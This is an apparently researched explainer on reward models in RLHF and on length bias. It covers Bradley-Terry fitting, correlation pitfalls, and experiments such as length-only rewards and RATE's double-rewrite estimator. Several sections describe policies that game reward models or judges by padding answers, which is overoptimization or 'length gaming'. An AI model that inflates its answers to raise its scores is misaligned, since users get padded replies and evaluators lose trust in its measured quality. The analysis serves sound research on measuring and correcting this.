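# Reward models as judges of reinforcement learning outputs, and the effect of response length

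## What a reward model's score means and how length can enter it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that should be higher the more people would like the answer. Language model developers use reward models in training because they can score millions of answers, which no team of human raters could do. They also use reward models as judges after training. Language models from two training runs answer the same questions, and the one with the higher average score is treated as the better one.

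Reward models often score long answers above short ones, and training often makes a language model's answers longer. One training run may therefore score higher than another because its answers are better or because they are longer, and the average score alone is not enough to determine which. This is partly because the score is less meaningful than its decimal places suggest.

### How a policy learns from a score

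In reinforcement learning, a language model is treated as a *policy*, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over possible answers. The user sees one answer sampled from that distribution. During training, the policy writes several answers, each answer receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The source of the scores is called the *reward signal*. It can be a reward model, a *verifier* (a program or model that checks an answer against a reference and returns right or wrong), a written rubric or a formula.

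Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the classic method into three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against that reward model. Lambert presents this method and the newer reinforcement learning with verifiers as complementary stages of modern training.

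The usual objective also charges the policy for straying. In the notation of Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, with x for the prompt and y for the answer, training maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy, reference)

Here r is the reward, the reference is normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training, KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The ideal solution has a simple form:

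new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β)

When β is 1, scoring one point higher than another answer raises an answer's probability relative to the other by a factor of 2.7. When β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, but the formula shows how a small, consistent bonus for length could substantially change a policy. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from summarizing Reddit posts. Without the KL penalty, average summary length rose from 51 to 220, and GPT-4, as judge, favoured the run with the shorter summaries by 58 percent to 42.

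### Fitting the score to pairs of answers

The reward model itself usually learns from comparisons. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. To turn these marks into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B on prompt x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that A wins is 50 percent. A lead of one point makes it 73 percent, and a lead of two points 88 percent. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, puts it, the difference in reward is the log odds that a human labeler will prefer one answer to the other.

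The InstructGPT team took a language model, removed the final layer that produces words, and had the network output one number instead. Training lowers the loss −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ) over all the pairs. This loss is large when the model scores the loser much higher than the winner, and close to zero when it scores the winner much higher.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted probabilities. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) calls the model "underdetermined" because if r(x, y) fits the data, so does r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is any amount that depends only on the prompt. Two reward models fitted to the same pairs may therefore have different offsets. The paper deals with pooling several reward models by taking the median or minimum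 of their scores, which makes no sense if each model has its own zero point for each prompt. Its solution was to add a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The InstructGPT team also shifted its scores, so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but this sets one constant for the whole model and doesn't change the offsets between prompts.

In principle, the offsets do no harm in training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that reward functions that differ only by such an offset imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. In the formula for the optimal policy, the offset multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same factor, exp(C(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to one.

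When a reward model is used to judge two runs, however, and one answers coding questions while the other answers cooking questions, the gap between their average scores includes the difference between the two sets of prompt offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested a similar case by giving five language models different mixes of prompts, in twenty random assignments, and ranking them by raw average score. Depending on the reward model, the ranking differed from the one on the full set of prompts in zero to twelve of the twenty assignments. On HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated answers, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in six reward models' scores, compared with about zero percent of the variation in the human ratings.

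However, the offsets carry some information about which prompts have good answers, even though nothing in the Bradley-Terry loss trains reward models to learn it. On HelpSteer, an older dataset where human ratings do vary by prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to pick the top 30 percent of answers from a mixed pool. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's offset made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a five-level helpfulness scale. Anyone comparing two runs can avoid relying on the offsets being informative by having both runs answer the same prompts, because the offset then cancels in each difference r(x, A) − r(x, B), as it did in training.

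### Why judging is harder when the reward signals differ

An *evaluator reward model* scores finished outputs and is distinct from the reward model used to train the policy. The same network can do both jobs, but in training it needs to guide the policy toward useful changes from its current behavior, while as an evaluator it has to compare policies fairly even though training may have changed them in quite different ways. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* that a reward model's bias toward length or style can produce wrong rankings of outputs and misleading evaluations of models, as well as bad training.

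When two runs share a reward signal and differ only in, say, the learning rate, their training signals are at least related to the judge in the same way, which isn't true of runs with different signals. One run may have trained on the judge itself, or on a reward model that started from the same language model or learned from the same annotators. Training then pushes the policy toward answers that the judge scores highly, including some that it scores highly by mistake, a process known as overoptimization. Training on a verifier doesn't push a policy toward the judge's mistakes in this way, because the reward doesn't come from the judge or a related model.

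The runs will probably also differ in length, because different signals affect length by different amounts. Shen and colleagues trained the same starting policy, based on the Alpaca model, against each of three reward models: an ordinary one, one produced by their method for removing length bias, and a small "bias-only" network whose input had random noise added so that it would learn length and little else. They then scored the outputs with five reward models, using prompts from the preference dataset rm-static.

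| Run | Average length | LLaMA judge | BLOOMZ judge | Debiased LLaMA judge | Debiased BLOOMZ judge | GPT-J judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 532 | 2.224 | 0.597 | 2.807 | 0.736 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary reward model | 721 | 2.563 | 0.931 | 3.414 | 0.931 | 0.291 |
| Debiased reward model | 617 | 2.587 | 0.919 | 3.428 | 0.968 | 0.289 |
| Bias-only reward model | 713 | 2.848 | 1.260 | 3.845 | 1.232 | 0.152 |

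Four judges ranked the bias-only run first by a clear margin, including the two that Shen and colleagues had built to ignore length. The GPT-J judge ranked it last, below the policy that had received no reinforcement learning. A researcher using only one of the first four judges would have concluded that length was the best of the three training signals.

Length can't be the whole explanation, since the bias-only run's answers scored higher than the ordinary run's despite being slightly shorter. Similarity between the judges and the training signal may have contributed, but the experiment does not isolate its effect, and Shen and colleagues report no human ratings of this run. The pattern was also weaker on their other set of prompts, where only one of the five judges ranked the bias-only run first, although the GPT-J judge again ranked it last.

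### Three ways length and score can be linked

A reward model may be right to give longer answers to the same prompt higher scores. Someone who asks how to fix a leaking tap needs all the steps, and giving them all takes more words than giving half. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour detailed answers, and that some users ask for long ones. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, into "desirability", which covers matters such as correctness and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which does depend on length. How much information people want varies with the question. According to *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, earlier attempts to remove the effect of length from reward models made them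 less accurate because they ignored this legitimate influence.

Annotators may also favour length itself. Faced with two answers about tax law that they cannot easily check, they may assume the longer one is more thorough. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a paper on the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM, lists an inclination towards "longer, well-structured responses" among the biases in its preference data. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model does not expose this bias. Suppose annotators respond to the true quality q of an answer plus a bonus b for each word. Then the score r = q + b × (number of words) reproduces their choices exactly, and more data from the same annotators would never reveal that part of r is not quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a systematic habit like this is "perfectly representable" by Bradley-Terry scores. One of its examples is a habit of favouring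 concise answers, so the error can favour short answers as well as long ones.

Length may also just correlate with whatever the reward model is responding to. Long answers tend to have more headings, lists and compliments to the user, and the model could be rewarding any of these. Lamparth and colleagues stress that such surface features correlate with one another and are partly informative about quality, so correcting for one can push the policy toward another. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, met the same problem with *LLM judges*, which are general language models prompted to score or compare answers. The judges rated longer answers as more sycophantic. They may have been reacting to length itself, or the longer answers may have contained more flattery, since "praise takes words", as the paper remarks.

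*Length bias* is a difference in score caused by length when the quality of the answer is held fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies the idea to mathematics questions, where an answer can be shortened or padded and stay correct. The test gives the reward model a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one, and it counts bias only when verbosity leads the model to favour the incorrect answer. Under a definition like this, rewarding the extra steps in the leaking tap answer is not bias, but rewarding length itself, as the annotator did, is. Features that tend to accompany length are harder to classify, because somebody has to decide whether a list or a heading is part of quality. Correlations between length and score are not enough to establish length bias, which requires an experiment that changes an answer's length and as little else as possible.

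### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Most papers nonetheless report correlations, which come in two kinds that readers easily confuse. The *pooled correlation* measures whether longer answers score higher across all answers to all prompts. The *within-prompt correlation* is calculated among different answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. An invented example with two prompts and three answers to each shows how much the two can differ.

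| Prompt | Length in words | Score | Score with 6 added to the vaccine prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Australia | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Name the capital of Australia | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Name the capital of Australia | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Explain how vaccines work | 200 | 0 | 6 |
| Explain how vaccines work | 220 | 1 | 7 |
| Explain how vaccines work | 240 | 2 | 8 |

Within each prompt, the reward model gives one more point for every twenty extra words, so the correlation between length and score is +1. Pooling all six answers, using the scores in the third column, gives a correlation of −0.84, because the vaccine prompt has long answers and low scores. A researcher who looked only at the pooled correlation would wrongly conclude that this reward model favours brevity.

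The last column adds 6 points to every answer about vaccines, which raises the pooled correlation to +0.88. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for both columns, and so is the policy that ideal training would produce. Lamparth and colleagues note that, in general, an offset that depends only on the prompt changes a reward's measured reliance on length but not the optimal policy. A pooled correlation therefore reflects both how the reward model treats length and the arbitrary zero point of its scores on each prompt. When two runs answer the same prompts, only the relation between length and score within each prompt can affect the comparison.

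Measuring the effect of length within a prompt requires several answers to that prompt. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) sampled eight answers per input, computed the correlation between length and reward among them, and averaged the result over inputs. *PIKA* (2025) provides a rougher check, using 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The pooled correlation between length and score was 0.31, and the longest answer scored highest for 30.8 percent of prompts. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems fair. But if length were irrelevant, the longest of five answers would score highest about 20 percent of the time, so the scores also favor longer answers somewhat within prompts.

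Real data can change sign between groups, as the invented data do. In *The Granularity Gap* the pooled correlation between length and judged sycophancy was +0.178. Among prompts in which the user leaned on authority it was +0.548, and among prompts in which the user fished for praise it was −0.163, because there the most flattering answers were short and effusive. (These are categories of prompt, not single prompts, and the score is a sycophancy rating, but the arithmetic is the same.)

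### From preference data to the reward model

A preference label records which answer won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if many of the winners in a dataset share a feature such as high detail, training may raise the weight of that feature on all prompts, including those where it is irrelevant. Even a small imbalance can have this effect. Suppose the longer answer wins 60 percent of the pairs, and a reward model's only input is which answer is longer. The model would minimize its loss by scoring the longer answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, on every prompt.

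In 2023, Shen and colleagues found that reward models tended to give longer outputs higher scores. They trained the models on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset, a large collection of human choices between an assistant's answers, and plotted score against length for 4,000 outputs of a policy that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They attribute the result to annotators' preference for longer answers. They call the correlation strong, but the coefficients in the paper's appendix are more modest, from 0.18 for the Alpaca model to 0.39 for BLOOMZ. These coefficients are pooled across prompts, so they also reflect differences in the prompts' score offsets.

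In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (ICLR 2026), Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models rely on the prompt. They trained six reward models on OpenAssistant, a public set of human-ranked conversations, and measured how often each model scored the human-preferred answer higher on held-out pairs. Accuracy was 56 to 64 percent with the real prompts, 58 to 65 percent when every prompt was replaced with the words "empty prompt", and 56 to 64 percent when each pair of answers was given a prompt from another pair. The models picked the same answer as they had with the real prompts in 85 to 92 percent of cases, so their choices depended little on whether the answer fitted the question.

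Length is a likely explanation, since 59.78 percent of the preferred answers in the test set were the longer of the two. Always picking the longer answer would have matched or beaten three of the six models on the original prompts. But the test doesn't establish that length is the cause, because clear writing and sensible formatting are also visible without the prompt. Cai and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite each pair twice, once with the preferred answer shorter and once with it longer, while keeping the meaning close to the original. Always picking the longer answer gets exactly half of those pairs right. Most of the reward models scored no higher than 60 percent on them, so the researchers developed a training method that teaches a reward model to recognize length instructions explicitly.

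These were weak reward models trained on one dataset, and the scores of newer ones do depend on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored answers from HelpSteer2 under randomly chosen wrong prompts, and the scores from five widely used reward models of about eight billion parameters fell by between 1.1 and 3.7 standard deviations. This is a large drop, but it doesn't show that the wrong prompt changes which of two answers scores higher, which Cai and colleagues found hard to change. If both scores fall by the same amount, the same answer still scores higher.

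## Training a model on length alone

If a reward model mostly rewards length, a formula that rewards only length should train a policy about as well. Prasann Singhal and three colleagues tested this in 2023 in *A Long Way to Go*. On two of their three datasets, the language models used as judges could barely distinguish a policy trained on a reward model from one trained on the formula. These judges also tended to favour long answers, which makes the result harder to interpret.

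### The datasets and the training runs

All three datasets concern helpfulness, but their preferences come from different sources. Lengths are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Long answers to general questions | Technical questions from StackExchange | Conversation over several turns |
| Source of the preferences | Human annotators | Upvotes | Prompts that ask a model for better or worse answers |
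| Number of pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Average answer length | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Within-prompt correlation of score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

For each dataset, the team started with an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B language model and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the pairs. They then trained the policy for 150 to 200 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.04. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

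The reward models' scores follow length closely, even though the preferences favour long answers only mildly. To find out why, the team tracked the gap between the two scores in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which means the reward model never learned to tell the answers apart. When it became confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, and its confident mistakes were mostly pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. Length was apparently one of the few features these models could learn easily.

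PPO doesn't lengthen answers under every reward. When the team trained a reward model on preferences for harmless answers, its scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. This makes sense because a refusal is short and usually harmless.

### Splitting the gain in reward

Training raised the average reward on all three datasets. To see how much of the gain came from longer answers, the team sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket they subtracted the average score before training from the average score after it. They then averaged these differences, giving each bucket a weight equal to the number of answers in it:

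gain at equal length = Σ (bucket's share of all answers) × (average score after − average score before)

Suppose a policy writes 80 short answers that score 0 and 20 long ones that score 1 before training. After training, it writes 20 short answers that score 0.1 and 80 long ones that score 1.1. The average score rises from 0.2 to 0.9, but short and long answers each improve by only 0.1. So about 14 percent of the 0.7 gain occurred at equal length, and the rest came from writing more long answers.

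| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Share at equal length, with β tripled | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

Nearly all of the gain on WebGPT came with longer answers, as did about three quarters of the gain on RLCD. The share seems smaller on Stack, but the policy there already wrote about 200 tokens before training and the team capped answers at about 256, so it had little room to gain from length. The team also suggests that length matters less for technical questions.

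These shares are rough because, on WebGPT and Stack, answer lengths before and after ordinary training barely overlapped, leaving few buckets with answers from both to compare. The team therefore added a run with a higher KL penalty, which kept the policy closer to where it started. The paper's figures also don't fully agree. This second run's gain on Stack is 0.67 in the split, but 0.25 when calculated from the average rewards reported elsewhere in the paper.

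Each length bucket also mixes answers to different prompts. Before training, a 200-token answer on WebGPT probably belonged to a question that needed that length, whereas after training almost any question could get one. Differences in baseline score between prompts therefore don't cancel when answers in the same bucket are compared before and after training. Even a perfect split would not measure length bias, because the part assigned to length includes any useful detail in the extra words.

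### A reward that only counts tokens

For the second experiment, the team replaced the reward model with a formula:

R(y) = 1 − | length(y) / L − 1 |

The reward depends only on how close an answer's length is to a target L, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1, and the reward falls linearly to 0 for an empty answer or one of 2L tokens. On WebGPT, any answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5, whether it was right, wrong or off topic. The team kept the KL penalty but also tried a run without it. For a comparison without training, they sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest.

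The judges were a pool of prompted OpenAI models (versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Davinci-003) that Dubois, Li and colleagues built for *AlpacaFarm* (2023) to imitate human annotators. The judges compared answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset. This table gives each method's average length and its win rate against the starting policy.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
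| PPO on length alone | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| PPO on length alone, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

The first version of *A Long Way to Go* also compared the two trained policies directly. The length-only run won 48 percent of the time on WebGPT, 43 percent on Stack and 48 percent on RLCD. With 500 prompts, chance alone moves a win rate by about two points, so the WebGPT and RLCD results are effectively ties, but the Stack result is a real loss. The two runs had looked equal on Stack when each was compared with the starting policy, and only the direct comparison showed that the judges preferred the run trained on the reward model.

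### Attempts to keep answers short

If the reward came largely through length, blocking length should show what else the policy could learn. The team tried four changes to PPO. They tripled the KL price, rescaled the rewards using a running mean and standard deviation, discarded outputs above a length limit, and subtracted a penalty that grew with length. They also tried three changes to the data used to fit the reward model:

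- Balancing the pairs, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones.
- Adding mismatched pairs, in which an answer to the right question beats a good answer to a different question.
- Keeping only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

The win rates below are against the ordinary PPO run. "Failed" means that reward did not rise during training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
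|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no PPO | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Higher KL price | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Long outputs discarded | 127 tokens, 48% | failed | failed |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
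| Balanced pairs | not run | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 tokens, 44% | 244 tokens, 44% | 97 tokens, 50% |

No method of shortening answers worked on every dataset. On WebGPT, the easiest case, rescaling the rewards shortened the average answer by about 100 tokens and barely lowered the win rate. On RLCD, every change that shortened answers lowered the win rate by at least six points. The judges' bias toward longer answers may account for some of that loss, so these figures could overstate how much shortening answers reduces their quality.

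Balancing the data had the largest effect on the reward models themselves. On WebGPT it changed the within-prompt correlation from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, close to chance, so the team did not train a policy with that reward model. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the balanced data no longer favored longer answers. Mismatched pairs lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets without hurting accuracy, but policies trained on those reward models still wrote 256 tokens on Stack and 112 on RLCD. A weaker correlation in the reward model does not guarantee shorter answers after training, since PPO can still exploit any remaining preference for length.

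The balanced run on Stack gave the most encouraging result. Its answers were shorter than the starting policy's, and they beat the ordinary run's answers, which averaged 257 tokens, 57 percent of the time. But that average is right at the generation limit, so many of the ordinary run's answers must have been cut off. One sample printed in the paper breaks off inside a code comment. The judges may have preferred the balanced run's answers because more of them were complete.

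### Why did the two runs tie?

The judges may have favored length itself, and both runs produced longer answers. Dubois and colleagues found that their pool chose the longer of two answers 64 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for human annotators. The pool therefore matches human preferences fairly well, but this doesn't show whether the humans preferred better content or just more of it.

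On WebGPT and RLCD, the judges did not simply favor the longer answer. The length-only answers on WebGPT were about half as long as those of the reward-model run, 118 tokens against 230, and still won 48 percent of the direct comparisons. Picking the longest of eight samples produced longer answers than training on length did, but performed worse. On RLCD, the run without a KL penalty produced answers of 163 tokens, which did much worse than answers of 98 tokens. The judges may still have favored moderately long answers and penalized repetition, which the experiment does not rule out. On Stack, a simple preference for length could still explain the results, because all four methods reached about 250 tokens and won between 57 and 59 percent of comparisons against the starting policy.

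The paper's title suggests that the policy learned little from the reward models except to write longer responses. This explanation is too strong for Stack, given the direct comparison and the gain at equal length, but it fits both experiments on WebGPT and RLCD. Even there, a tie only shows that the reward-model run had no advantage these judges could detect. If it had made fewer factual errors, judges who don't check facts carefully would have missed the improvement.

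The remaining possibility is that longer answers were better, and that both rewards led the policy to them. The team concedes that answers of the right length are "often more informative and more useful". In one of its examples, a multiple-choice question asks which mixture a magnet can separate. Before PPO, the policy answered paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, but added a paragraph that was partly wrong. In another example, the trained policy padded its answer, explaining at length that the reason adults don't roll out of bed is mostly "a matter of choice and comfort". The team collected no human ratings and did not measure correctness, so the data don't show whether the added length more often improved answers or padded them.

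Some extra length seems to help on tasks where correctness is easy to check. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared the mathematics benchmark results of policies trained with different length controls. For many combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose with length up to a peak and then levelled off or fell. This makes the third explanation plausible for chat answers but doesn't establish it, because working through a calculation is different from explaining something to a user.

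It is still strange that a reward with no information about content improved WebGPT answers while adding only 18 tokens on average. The team hypothesizes that the KL penalty contributed to the improvement. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting policy and so incurs a large penalty, and adding description may be the least penalized way to write more. Win rates on WebGPT and RLCD were lower without the penalty, which fits this hypothesis. The shortest answers, which had the most reward to gain under the formula, may also have grown by more than the average.

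Any benefit from training on length alone doesn't last. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) rewarded a policy with one point per hundred words, with no target length, for up to 5,000 PPO steps. Singhal's team had trained for at most 400. Kim and Seo tracked quality with Starling-34B, a much larger reward model. Its score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily while the length reward kept rising.

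Win rates judged by GPT-4 hardly registered the damage. In the experiment on AlpacaFarm data, the win rate rose from 23.2 to 24.1 percent, while the share of sentences relevant to the question fell from 88.2 to 64.5 percent. The score on SuperNI, a collection of ordinary language tasks, dropped from 34.9 to 7.4. (SuperNI measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a rambling answer can lose points even if it contains the right one.)

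Kim and Seo then multiplied the length reward by the fraction of three-word sequences in the answer that were distinct, which discourages repetition. This formula still did not take the question into account, but the policy trained on it reached a win rate of 41.6 percent, compared with 34.1 percent for a policy trained on UltraRM-13B, a well-regarded reward model. Its SuperNI score was only 13.1, against 28.8 for the UltraRM policy, so choosing by win rate alone would have been a mistake for anyone who also needed the model to do SuperNI tasks. On Anthropic's data, the UltraRM policy had the higher win rate, 28.0 percent to 20.3 percent, and a policy trained on Starling-34B did best on both datasets. Good reward models can therefore train a policy to do more than write longer answers, at least as GPT-4 judges it.

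### A recent case with a stricter judge

The judges so far were asked which answer was better, a question vague enough that they could favor longer answers. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an LLM judge to look for any critical failure, meaning a flaw serious enough to prevent someone from reaching a practical goal. The benchmark gives a model the goal, such as making glazed nuts in a slow cooker, and the available resources. The model must write a specified number of steps, each a single concise sentence. Its score is the percentage of answers without a critical failure. The judge is an eight-billion-parameter model trained to imitate GPT-5, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.5 percent of 200 test cases.

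Chang and colleagues also used this judge as a reward signal, adding one reward for correct formatting and another for length. The length reward is 1 if an answer is within 20 percent of the length of a reference answer, and it decays exponentially outside that range. An answer 53 percent too long gets about 0.13, so it loses nearly as much reward as it would for a critical failure. For two models, they also ran the training without the length reward.

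| Model | Before training | Trained with the length reward | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3 | 43.5 (98 tokens) | 54.4 (130 tokens) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 48.6 (97 tokens) | 67.0 (149 tokens) |

Dropping the length reward raised the smaller model's score by 11 points and the larger model's by 18. The larger model scored within a point of GPT-5's 68.0 on the same benchmark, which is suspiciously good for a model of its size. Chang and colleagues call the extra gains "consistent with length gaming" and treat the runs with the length reward as their real results.

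Two pieces of evidence support this reading. In early tests, rewriting procedures to be wordier, while trying not to add information, could raise scores. In a regression on the answers of seven models, controlling for topic, number of steps and number of resources, each percentage point of extra length relative to the reference multiplied the odds of passing by about 1.015, an effect that compounds as length increases. Applied to the scores of the runs with the length reward, the regression predicts that the smaller model would score about 56 and the larger one about 68 at the lengths they reached without that reward, close to the actual scores of 54.4 and 67.0.

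The usual relation between length and passing is therefore strong enough to account for the whole difference. But the regression doesn't show why longer answers pass more often, and on this task an obvious reason is that they include details the cook needs. Answers often fail because they omit times, temperatures or quantities. For example, "cook on low" fails where "cook on low for two to three hours with the lid off" passes. With the number of steps fixed, a policy can add such details only by writing longer steps. So some of the extra 11 and 18 points may be real improvement that the length reward suppressed.

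Overoptimization may also explain some of the difference, since the same judge supplied the reward and the final score, and longer steps may have allowed more of it. Chang and colleagues also label the runs without the length reward as preliminary, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

To check their main results, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rescore the runs trained with the length reward. Each Qwen model still gained about 9 points with GPT-5 as judge and 8 to 9 with Gemini. They did not rescore the runs trained without the length reward. Even that would not have settled whether the longer instructions were better, because other language models may also favor length, and GPT-5 supplied the labels used to train the original judge. Having people check whether the longer instructions omit fewer necessary details would provide better evidence.

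## Rewriting answers to test whether length itself raises the score

The ideal test for length bias would change only the length of an answer and then score both versions. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators; Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024, published at ICML 2025) approximates this by having a language model rewrite the answers. On popular reward models, this method gave a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers.

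### The causal effect of length

The simple comparison sorts answers into long and short and subtracts one average from the other:

naive difference = average score of long answers − average score of short answers

Suppose a reward model scores answers only on correctness, and the long answers in a dataset are correct more often. The naive difference will be positive, even though adding words to an answer would not change its score. If the answers belong to different prompts, the arbitrary offsets between prompts also distort the comparison.

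Reber and colleagues replace this with the *average treatment effect*, a standard quantity in causal inference. For each answer, imagine a long version Y(1) and a short version Y(0) that are identical in every other respect. Then

average treatment effect = average of [ R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0)) ]

This formula expresses length bias, and the offset cancels because both versions answer the same prompt. But a dataset contains only one of the two versions, so someone has to write the other.

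Researchers still use the naive approach of comparing scores across existing answers of different lengths because it needs no rewriting. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests how sensitive reward models for mathematics are to length by plotting average score against the length of the preferred answers. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so this plot mixes the effect of length with differences between problems.

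### Why one rewrite is not enough

*RATE* uses GPT-4o to rewrite answers, with instructions to make each one longer or shorter and change nothing else. But GPT-4o also corrects typos, removes stray HTML tags, tidies the formatting and adopts a slightly formal tone, and any of these changes may affect the reward model's score.

Suppose length adds L points to an answer's score and polish adds P. Lengthening a short, sloppy answer also polishes it, so the score rises by L + P, which overstates the effect of length. Shortening a long, sloppy answer polishes it too, so the score falls by only L − P, which understates the effect. The two errors would cancel if long and short answers were equally common and equally sloppy, but in real datasets they rarely are.

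The solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the answer twice. It lengthens a short answer, then shortens the result, and the researchers compare the scores of these two versions, ignoring the original. Both versions have GPT-4o's polish, so P cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

One of the paper's examples is a response explaining why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good. ArmoRM, a public reward model, gave the short original 0.113, the longer rewrite 0.127 and the re-shortened version 0.138. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite would suggest that length added 0.013 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives −0.011, because the short, polished version scored highest.

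Writing Re(y, long) for the result of asking GPT-4o to make answer y longer, the estimate for each answer is:

- if the original is short: R(x, Re(y, long)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, long), short))
- if the original is long: R(x, Re(Re(y, short), long)) − R(x, Re(y, short))

Averaging the score differences over all answers estimates the average treatment effect of length. Averaging over only the short originals estimates the effect of lengthening short answers, which is probably more relevant to anyone worried about a policy that has learned to write more. Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice cost the team only about $60.

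Reber and colleagues prove that the estimator is correct on average, and converges to the true effect as the data grow, under two assumptions. The accidental changes must add a separate amount to the score:

R = (part that depends on the prompt, length and unchanged features) + (part that depends on the prompt and the accidental changes)

Polish must change the score by the same amount in a long answer as in a short one. The accidental changes must also come from the same distribution whether GPT-4o is lengthening or shortening an answer. If it writes more formally when it lengthens, the effect of formality won't cancel out, and the estimated effect of length will include it.

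### Tests with a known answer

To check the method, the team needed cases where they already knew the true effect. In one case, they added typos to IMDB movie reviews, but only to reviews that began with a vowel. They estimated how much starting with a vowel affects the score from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, another public reward model. The true effect should be close to zero.

The naive estimate became more negative as the team added more typos, because the reward model gives text with typos lower scores. The single-rewrite estimate did too, because GPT-4o corrected spelling even though it was asked only to change how the review began. One review rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when it lost both its opening vowel and its typos. Restoring the vowel left the score at −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate for that review was correctly zero. The average double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many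 typos the team added. In another review, GPT-4o corrected only the first sentence, but the remaining typos appeared in both rewrites, so their effects cancelled out.

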